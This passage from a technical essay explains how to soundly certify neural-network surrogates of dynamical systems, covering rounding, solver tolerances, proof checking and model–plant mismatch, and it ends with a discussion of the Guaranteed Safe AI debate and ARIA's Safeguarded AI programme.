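Murray uses these bounds to certify classifiers, but the same reasoning applies to surrogates. If D is the bound for the output layer, the running network is within ε + D of f. For the original one-neuron surrogate in 32-bit arithmetic, only the final addition contributes a noticeable error, at most about 0.00000006, so the bound rises from 0.0625 to 0.06250006. For the version that adds and subtracts 100 million, the standard rounding bound is about 4, half the spacing between neighbouring 32-bit numbers of that size. Adding this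 to ε gives a total of about 4, from which a reader would correctly conclude that the certificate is useless.

For most of Murray's networks, the margin only slightly reduced the share of test images certified. The share fell from 95.74% to 95.50% on a set of handwritten digits. It fell much further on CIFAR-10, a harder set of colour photographs, from 46.12% to 18.90%, though using measurements from a 64-bit run of the same network raised it to 32.95%. The method certified nothing for 16-bit networks. It requires activation functions that a computer evaluates without rounding, such as ReLU, so it does not cover sigmoid networks. Murray checked the theory in a proof assistant, but the Python program that applies it is unverified.

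Exact arithmetic avoids rounding in the verifier but can be very slow. One preliminary calculation for the CIFAR-10 network took tens of hours with exact fractions. Murray's version, which uses 64-bit arithmetic and keeps a proved bound on the accumulated rounding error, took 19.5 seconds and gave almost the same result.

### Solver tolerances and badly scaled constants

Mixed-integer solvers accept small violations of their constraints. For example, they may treat a binary variable as 0 when its value is 0.00001. This is harmless with tight big-M limits. In the one-neuron example, the constraint h ≤ 0.5β then lets the neuron output at most 0.000005 when it should be off. If the user sets the limits to −100,000 and 100,000, the same discrepancy lets the "off" neuron output 1, and the computed worst error rises from 0.0625 to 1.0625.

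That bound is useless but still sound, because the extra freedom can only raise the maximum. Other tolerances can make the result too low. A solver typically stops when changing any variable would improve the result by no more than, say, a millionth per unit of change. If a variable can range over a million units, the solver may miss an improvement of 1. The δ in dReal is safer because it can produce only spurious counterexamples.

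Users can also read off the wrong number. A solver may report its best solution as optimal once its two bounds are within 0.01% of each other, but only the upper bound, which is slightly higher than that solution's value, is certified.

The first remedy is to use the tightest provable big-M limits, computed with outward rounding so that they don't exclude real states. The second is to recheck the solver's final bound in exact arithmetic, which takes much less computation than solving the whole problem that way.

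### Certifying one network and running another

Engineers often compress a network after training by storing its weights with fewer digits, which is called quantisation. Suppose this changes the coefficient in the term 0.5x of the one-neuron surrogate to 0.52. The worst error rises from 0.0625 to 0.0776, at x = 0.76, so the old certificate is false for the new network. The engineer can certify the new network directly, or bound the difference between the two networks and add that bound to ε. Here the difference is at most 0.02, which gives a valid bound of 0.0825.

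Quantisation can also remove rounding errors. Jia and Rinard describe a scheme designed so that every exact result is a multiple of a fixed step. If the step is more than twice the largest possible rounding error, rounding each computed result to the nearest multiple recovers the exact value.

Exporting a network to another file format can also change it. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways this happens. Some export tools record only the operations performed in one run and so miss branches that other inputs would take. An operation's meaning can depend on the version of the format. Other common faults involve padding, number formats and the preparation of inputs. If a surrogate expects angles in radians and the surrounding program supplies degrees, the certificate is correct but describes a different calculation from the one the program performs.

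The verifier should therefore read the same file that the machine will run, and the verified graph should include the input preparation. A shared file still doesn't guarantee identical outputs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that every entrant used a standard format called ONNX, but for some entrants the network output listed with a counterexample differed from what the organisers' software computed for the same input.

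Another option is to verify the program code that implements the network, including its rounding, but current tools often fail at this. In the 912 tests in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), the tool ESBMC, run without added models of the mathematical library functions, gave 162 correct verdicts and no wrong ones, but ran out of time or memory on the rest. CBMC gave 371 correct verdicts but reported 121 violations that did not exist. PeSCo wrongly accepted 10 programs.

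The reference model can also differ from its certified description. Suppose the formula is x², but the simulator's code also caps the result at 0.9. At x = 1 the surrogate gives 1 and the simulator gives 0.9, an error of 0.1 that the certificate rules out. A physical constant rounded differently or an integration error that has not been bounded has the same effect. Generating the simulator and the verifier's formula from one source avoids some of these faults. Otherwise the engineer must prove a bound on the difference between them and again add it to ε.

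### A domain that is only partly certified

A verifier may leave some boxes uncertified because it found a violation or ran out of time. In the Koopman test of Mathiesen and colleagues, it certified 99.03% of the domain. That percentage measures area, so the system could still visit the remaining 0.97% often. If every trajectory passes through an uncertified box, the certificate covers no complete trajectory.

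Mathiesen and colleagues suggest restricting the system to the certified regions. In a reachability calculation, the domain X then consists only of the boxes certified for every output, so a set that touches any other box has left the domain.

### Proofs that a second program can check

A verifier may contain bugs even if it handles rounding carefully. A mature verifier is a large program, and *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes verifying one directly as nearly infeasible. A more practical approach is to have the verifier output a proof that a separate program checks. This helps only if the checker is much simpler than the verifier and gives strong guarantees of its own.

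A claimed violation is easy to check by evaluating the surrogate and the dynamics model at the reported state. To show that no violation exists, the verifier can produce a proof tree. Each branching point splits the problem according to whether a neuron is on or off, and each leaf gives a set of multipliers that combine the linear constraints into a contradiction. The Farkas lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever the linear constraints have no solution.

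The one-neuron example needs only two leaves to show that the surrogate is never too high by 0.07 or more. Let y stand for x². When the neuron is off, a violation would require

0.5x − y ≥ 0.07,

while the tangent to x² at 0.25 gives

y − 0.5x ≥ −0.0625.

Adding the two lines gives 0 ≥ 0.0075, which is impossible. When the neuron is on, a violation would require 1.5x − 0.5 − y ≥ 0.07, and the tangent at 0.75 gives y − 1.5x ≥ −0.5625. Adding these gives −0.5 ≥ −0.4925, which is also impossible. The checker only has to add inequalities, which it can do with exact fractions. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that checking such a certificate takes time proportional to the size of the constraints and the numbers in them, and that the result doesn't depend on the solver's tolerances.

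The checker does not establish that the tangents lie below x², so that fact needs its own proof. The method of Mathiesen and colleagues would have the same gap. A proof from Marabou, the network verifier they use, could cover the search on each box but not the calculation of the Taylor band.

Marabou has produced proofs of this kind since *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022). If a rounding error makes Marabou wrongly report that no violation exists, the proof should fail the check, which alerts the user. But Marabou's built-in checker also uses floating point, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) moved the checker to exact arithmetic, and *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) proved its core correct.

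The main drawback is the size of the proofs, since the tree can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) removes intermediate results that the final proof doesn't need. This made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but added 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) instead proves the property for a simplified network, then proves that the simplification is valid.

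Proof checking is still uncommon. Isac and colleagues count only a handful of attempts to make network verifiers produce proofs. The 2025 competition accepted a tool's claim that a property holds unless another tool supplied a valid counterexample. Tools lost 150 points for a wrong answer and earned 10 for a correct one. This scoring encourages caution but doesn't guarantee that any individual result is correct.

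Work in 2026 has widened the range of certificates proof assistants can check. George and colleagues can check CROWN-type bounds in Lean, including examples with networks that solve differential equations, but the GPU code that runs the networks is still unverified. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) still lists importing verifiers' proofs into its own system as future work.

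### Conditions for a sound inflation

An engineer can call an inflated reachable set sound only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The certificate names the reference model exactly, including its constants and any integrator and step size. If the safety claim concerns a different version, such as the exact flow or the simulator's code, ε includes a proved bound on the difference.
2. The value of ε is a proved upper bound for every output. A truncated search or an estimated Lipschitz constant does not provide one.
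3. The domain X contains only states and inputs that the proof covers, with every uncertified box removed.
4. The verifier rounds outward and accounts for its solver's tolerances, or an independent checker confirms the result in exact arithmetic. Any bounds on f that the checker takes as given have their own proof.
5. The network in the reachability calculation is the one that the verifier certified. If someone also runs the network and relies on its output, ε includes a proved margin for rounding, and the file, number format and input preparation match those in the certificate.
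6. The reachability tool applies ε at every step, or at every instant for a vector field, and rounds its own sets outward.
7. Each set lies inside X before the tool takes the next step, or a separate proof justifies discarding the part outside. In continuous time, the same holds throughout the motion between steps.

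## Why the bound does not reach the physical system

An inflated set that meets all of these conditions contains every state that the reference model f can reach. But an engineer usually wants to know what a machine will do, and the machine may not behave as f predicts. As before, g is the physical system, or plant, and here g(x) is the state it moves to from x.

The certificate proves that |f(x) − N(x)| ≤ ε for every x in X. The plant does not appear in that statement. To compare the surrogate with the plant, an engineer has to go through f:

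|g(x) − N(x)| ≤ |g(x) − f(x)| + |f(x) − N(x)| ≤ |g(x) − f(x)| + ε.

No computation on N and f alone can bound the model mismatch at x, |g(x) − f(x)|. Suppose a verifier analysed N and f and returned a bound of 0.1 on the mismatch. Its inputs would be the same if the plant differed from f by 1,000, so it would still return 0.1, and that bound would be false.

The triangle inequality also gives a lower bound of |g(x) − f(x)| − ε on the surrogate's error relative to the plant, as it did for the student network in the Lorenz benchmark.

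### A plant that differs from its model

Suppose the plant in the running example is really g(x) = 1.3x², while the engineer's reference model is still x². The surrogate and its certified bound of 0.0625 stay the same.

| x | Reference f(x) | Surrogate N(x) | Inflated interval | Plant g(x) | Inside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.0625 to 0.1875 | 0.08125 | yes |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.1875 to 0.3125 | 0.325 | no |
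| 0.75 | 0.5625 | 0.625 | 0.5625 to 0.6875 | 0.73125 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9375 to 1.0625 | 1.3 | no |

A more accurate surrogate would not help. If N matched f exactly, ε would be zero and the prediction from x = 0.5 would be the single value 0.25, which still differs from 0.325. A looser bound of 0.1 would give an interval from 0.15 to 0.35, which contains 0.325, but only by accident, and the same bound fails at x = 0.75.

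Over several steps, the plant can behave in ways that f cannot. Starting from x = 0.8, f gives 0.64, 0.41 and 0.17, and continues towards zero. The plant instead rises to 0.83, 0.90 and 1.05, leaving the domain on the third step. This also undermines the earlier argument for discarding any part of a set above 1, because doing so would remove states that the plant reaches.

A surrogate can also, by luck, be closer to the plant than its reference is. In this example N is never below f and the plant is above f, so part of the surrogate's error cancels the mismatch. For x above 0.3125, N is closer to the plant than f is, except at 0.5 and 1, where N and f are equal. If the plant were 0.7x² instead, N would never be closer than f. The certificate is identical in both cases, so the engineer would need information about the plant to know which one applies.

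### Adding the mismatch to the reference model

The reference model can include the mismatch as a disturbance of size up to δ, which Abate and colleagues allow. If the plant's rate of change is always within δ of f(x), and N(x) is within ε − δ of f(x), then the plant's rate of change is within ε of N(x), so the soundness theorem applies to the plant as well.

This argument is valid, and it also applies to model errors other than a wrong coefficient. The disturbance can vary with time or depend on variables the state leaves out, such as temperature or wear, as long as its size never exceeds δ.

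However, δ is an input to the method. The SMT solver receives ε − δ as the tolerance to check, and no step compares δ with the plant. If an engineer enters a value that is too small, the proof is still correct, but it covers a family of systems that does not include the plant. The method replaces the assumption that f describes the plant exactly with the weaker, more believable assumption that f describes it to within δ. This assumption still needs support from outside the proof.

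A δ large enough to bound the mismatch can make the result useless. The mismatch in the example is 0.3x², which reaches 0.3 at x = 1, so a constant δ must be at least 0.3. Adding the surrogate's error gives 0.3625, and the predicted interval from x = 0.5 runs from −0.1125 to 0.6125. An engineer who knew that the mismatch grows with the state could use 0.3x² instead of a constant, which narrows the interval to between 0.1125 and 0.3875.

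The form of the uncertainty also matters for stability. Smith and Doyle (1992), in *Model Validation*, point out that a linear model with only additive noise cannot account for a loss of stability that the model does not predict. For example, if the reference is 0.9x and the plant is 1.1x, the mismatch is 0.2|x|, so a constant δ covers it only while |x| is at most 5δ. Disturbances of up to δ can never push the reference state beyond 10δ if it starts at zero, but the plant state grows without limit from any nonzero value.

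Smith and Doyle work in robust control, the design of controllers for a set of possible plants. Their models therefore also allow bounded perturbations inside the dynamics, such as an unknown change of up to 0.2 in the coefficient. But they write that the theory establishes nothing about the stability or performance of the actual physical system. An engineer still has to choose the bounds, and Smith and Doyle know of no systematic theory for doing so.

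### What experiments can establish

Engineers can test a proposed bound on the mismatch against measurements. Smith and Doyle start from a model with stated limits on noise and perturbations, and a recorded input and output from the plant. They check whether any noise and perturbation within those limits would make the model produce exactly the recorded output from the recorded input. If none would, the recording invalidates the model. Otherwise, the model is consistent with the recording, but a later experiment may still invalidate it. Smith and Doyle call the term "model validation" misleading because an experiment can only invalidate a model.

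Suppose an engineer puts the example plant at x = 0.5 and reads the next state with a sensor accurate to 0.02. The sensor reads 0.325 and the reference predicts 0.25, so the mismatch at this state is at least 0.055. This rules out δ = 0.05 but not δ = 0.06, even though the plant's worst mismatch is five times 0.06.

If the sensor were accurate only to 0.08, the same reading would not even refute δ = 0, because noise alone could explain the difference. Smith and Doyle describe this as a general problem, since an engineer can often attribute the differences between model and measurement entirely to noise or entirely to perturbations, and may need many experiments to separate the two.

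Smith and Doyle's test uses measurements in the frequency domain, where signals are split into oscillations of different speeds. *A time-domain approach to model validation* (Poolla, Khargonekar and colleagues, 1994) tests recordings over time directly. *Nonlinear Functional Characterizations of Uncertainty in Model Validation* (Smith and Dullerud, 2002) restates one of the 1994 paper's results, for an unknown linear perturbation that can amplify signals by at most a factor of γ. Such a perturbation can explain a recording if and only if, at every step, the sum of the squared outputs so far is at most γ² times the sum of the squared inputs so far.

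For example, let the perturbation's inputs be 1 and 1 and its outputs 0.2 and 0.4. The first step requires γ to be at least 0.2. After the second step, the squared outputs sum to 0.2 and the squared inputs to 2, so γ must be at least √0.1, or about 0.32. The data rule out only smaller values. Smith and Dullerud therefore describe such a test as giving a lower bound on the mismatch between the model and the physical system.

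Reachset conformance testing applies similar reasoning to reachable sets. Engineers record trajectories of the plant, compute the model's reachable set for each experiment, and enlarge δ until the sets contain all the recordings. In the example, one-step recordings from x = 0.5 and x = 0.6 with a perfect sensor would give δ = 0.108. A later run from x = 0.9 would have a mismatch of 0.243.

A lower bound from samples is the same difficulty that arose when comparing N with f, and the covering argument can again turn it into an upper bound. The slope of g − f in the example is at most 0.6. Suppose the engineer measures the plant at 0, 0.1 and so on up to 1, and the readings happen to be exact, though the sensor is only guaranteed to 0.02. The largest measured difference is 0.3, so the mismatch is at most

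0.3 + 0.02 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.35.

The slope limit of a machine, unlike that of a formula, is a physical assumption, and so is the sensor's accuracy. The engineer must also assume that the machine was in the intended state for each measurement and that it will not change afterwards. Long experience or well-tested physics may strongly support these assumptions, but a proof about N and f adds no support.

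Smith and Doyle suggest dealing with change by continuing to run the test while the system operates. The smallest noise and perturbation that explain the data should grow slowly as a part wears out and jump when it fails.

### Statistical bounds on the plant

Sampling from the plant can also support a claim about probability. In *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh study systems with a simulator but no usable equations. They train a surrogate on simulated trajectories, compute its reachable set, and inflate that set using conformal inference, which ranks the surrogate's errors on held-out trajectories. With 99 held-out trajectories and a permitted failure rate of 5%, for example, they inflate the set by the 95th smallest error. The surrogate's error on a new trajectory from the same distribution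 then has at least a 95% probability of being no larger than that.

If the trajectories come from the plant itself, such a bound covers both the surrogate's error and the model mismatch, without any reference model. But unlike a certified bound, it holds only with a given probability, for states drawn from the same distribution as the data. Suppose the engineer draws states of the example plant uniformly between 0 and 1. The surrogate's error relative to the plant exceeds about 0.248 only when x is above 0.95, so with plenty of data the 95% bound will be close to 0.248. If the system in use always operates with x above 0.95, the error will exceed that bound every time, even though the bound was correct for the uniform distribution.

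Hashemi and colleagues give a guarantee that holds for every distribution of real trajectories within a distance τ of the simulated one. One distance they consider is total variation, the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for the same event. With τ = 0.03, a permitted failure rate of 5% and 10,000 held-out trajectories, their formula sets the bound at roughly the 98th percentile of the errors instead of the 95th. If τ is 0.05 or more, the method cannot give a finite bound at that failure rate.

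The user chooses τ, just as the user of a neural abstraction chooses δ. Simulated data alone cannot show that the chosen value is large enough, because the same simulator could describe the real system well or badly.

### Plants that are programs

The mismatch can be zero when the thing being modelled is a program. Several of the networks described earlier, including one that Bemporad trained, replace a predictive controller. A verifier can analyse the same controller code that the machine runs. A certified bound would then limit the difference between the network's command and the command the original controller would have given in the same state.

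The bound covers the network's error relative to the known dynamics model, so it does not yet apply to the machine under control. Alsmeier and colleagues design a controller to withstand the network's error, and they use equations for a chemical reactor to show that the reactor stays within its limits. A real reactor may depart from those equations, and the bound does not cover that difference. Applying the result to a physical system also assumes that the computer executes the program as written, which is usually a much safer assumption than the accuracy of a chemical process model.

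### The debate over guaranteed safe AI

The same gap is a central issue in a debate about whether proofs can make advanced AI safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes systems with three components. A world model, which has the same role as f, describes how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The paper ranks ways of building the world model by how much safety each would give if it worked. Trained black-box simulators are at level 1, causal models fully audited by human experts at level 3, and models formally verified as sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws at level 4. A level 4 model would in effect come with a proved δ, if the laws are right and apply to the situation.

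Critics object that such proofs do not cover the physical world. Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives the example of the Perseverance lander, whose engineers formally verified its onboard software. The proof covered design errors in the software, but not the physical process of landing on Mars or a defective transistor in the computer. Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that a world model has not solved the problem but only "moved it around a bit", because someone must still show that the model matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather analyse specific threats directly.

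Supporters accept that the guarantees concern a model. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. They calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most η at each step, a policy proved safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − η)ⁿ. With η = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is only about 37%, and η is itself a belief about the world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* adds that a model can be sound without being exact. For example, a model that specifies only that a temperature is below 50 degrees is correct whenever the real temperature is below 50.

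This answers the objection that an imperfect model makes a proof worthless. It leaves open whether anyone can model complicated systems, especially those that include people, loosely enough for the model to be true and tightly enough to prove anything useful. The prediction with δ = 0.3 shows that these aims can conflict even for a system with one variable.

The same essay proposes monitoring the system and switching to a more cautious controller if observations depart from the model. A reader's comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that monitoring would be pointless if there were a real guarantee, and dismisses the idea that useful sound over-approximations are feasible. The first part of this objection is weak, since the guarantee is conditional on the model and a monitor tests that condition. For the plant 1.3x², a monitor that compares each new state with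 the inflated interval raises an alarm after every step that starts above about 0.48 and after no others. But a step from x = 0.9 takes the plant to 1.053, outside the domain, before the monitor raises the alarm. The backup controller must then recover from that state, and any proof that it can do so also needs a model.

In the comments on Dickson's essay, Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, argues that physicists already have a complete formal account of the laws behind everyday phenomena and that engineering disciplines base their models on those laws. Another commenter replies that the approximations linking fundamental physics to practical models are specific to each application, and that engineers usually fill the gaps with measurements. A proof of δ would need a rigorous error bound for each of these approximations. Dalrymple and colleagues also acknowledge that perfect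 laws would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic, for example, depends on facts about human cells that physics alone does not supply.

Since then, one of the main research programmes in this area has moved towards software. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) originally aimed its Safeguarded AI programme at controlling physical systems such as power grids. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple describes widening it to include software and hardware verification, with a formally verified firewall as a leading candidate for a first demonstration. In the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann makes cybersecurity the initial focus and cites the seL4 microkernel, a small verified operating-system core that withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

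Software removes much of the mismatch but not all of it. A commenter on Dickson's essay points out that a programmer can hope to prove that a program meets its specification. Proving that it never harms any other system is much harder, because a sequence of ordinary requests might trigger an unknown bug in a database server on the internet. The proof would need a model of that server, including the bug.

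The 2026 plan still includes physical systems, such as energy networks and medical devices, as later applications. For these, Ammann describes planning tools whose recommendations have guarantees "relative to a formal model", and control systems that combine a main controller with a runtime monitor and a backup. As AI does more of the proof work, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit. Anyone who receives a proof from another organisation will also need good reason to believe that it is about the system they actually have.
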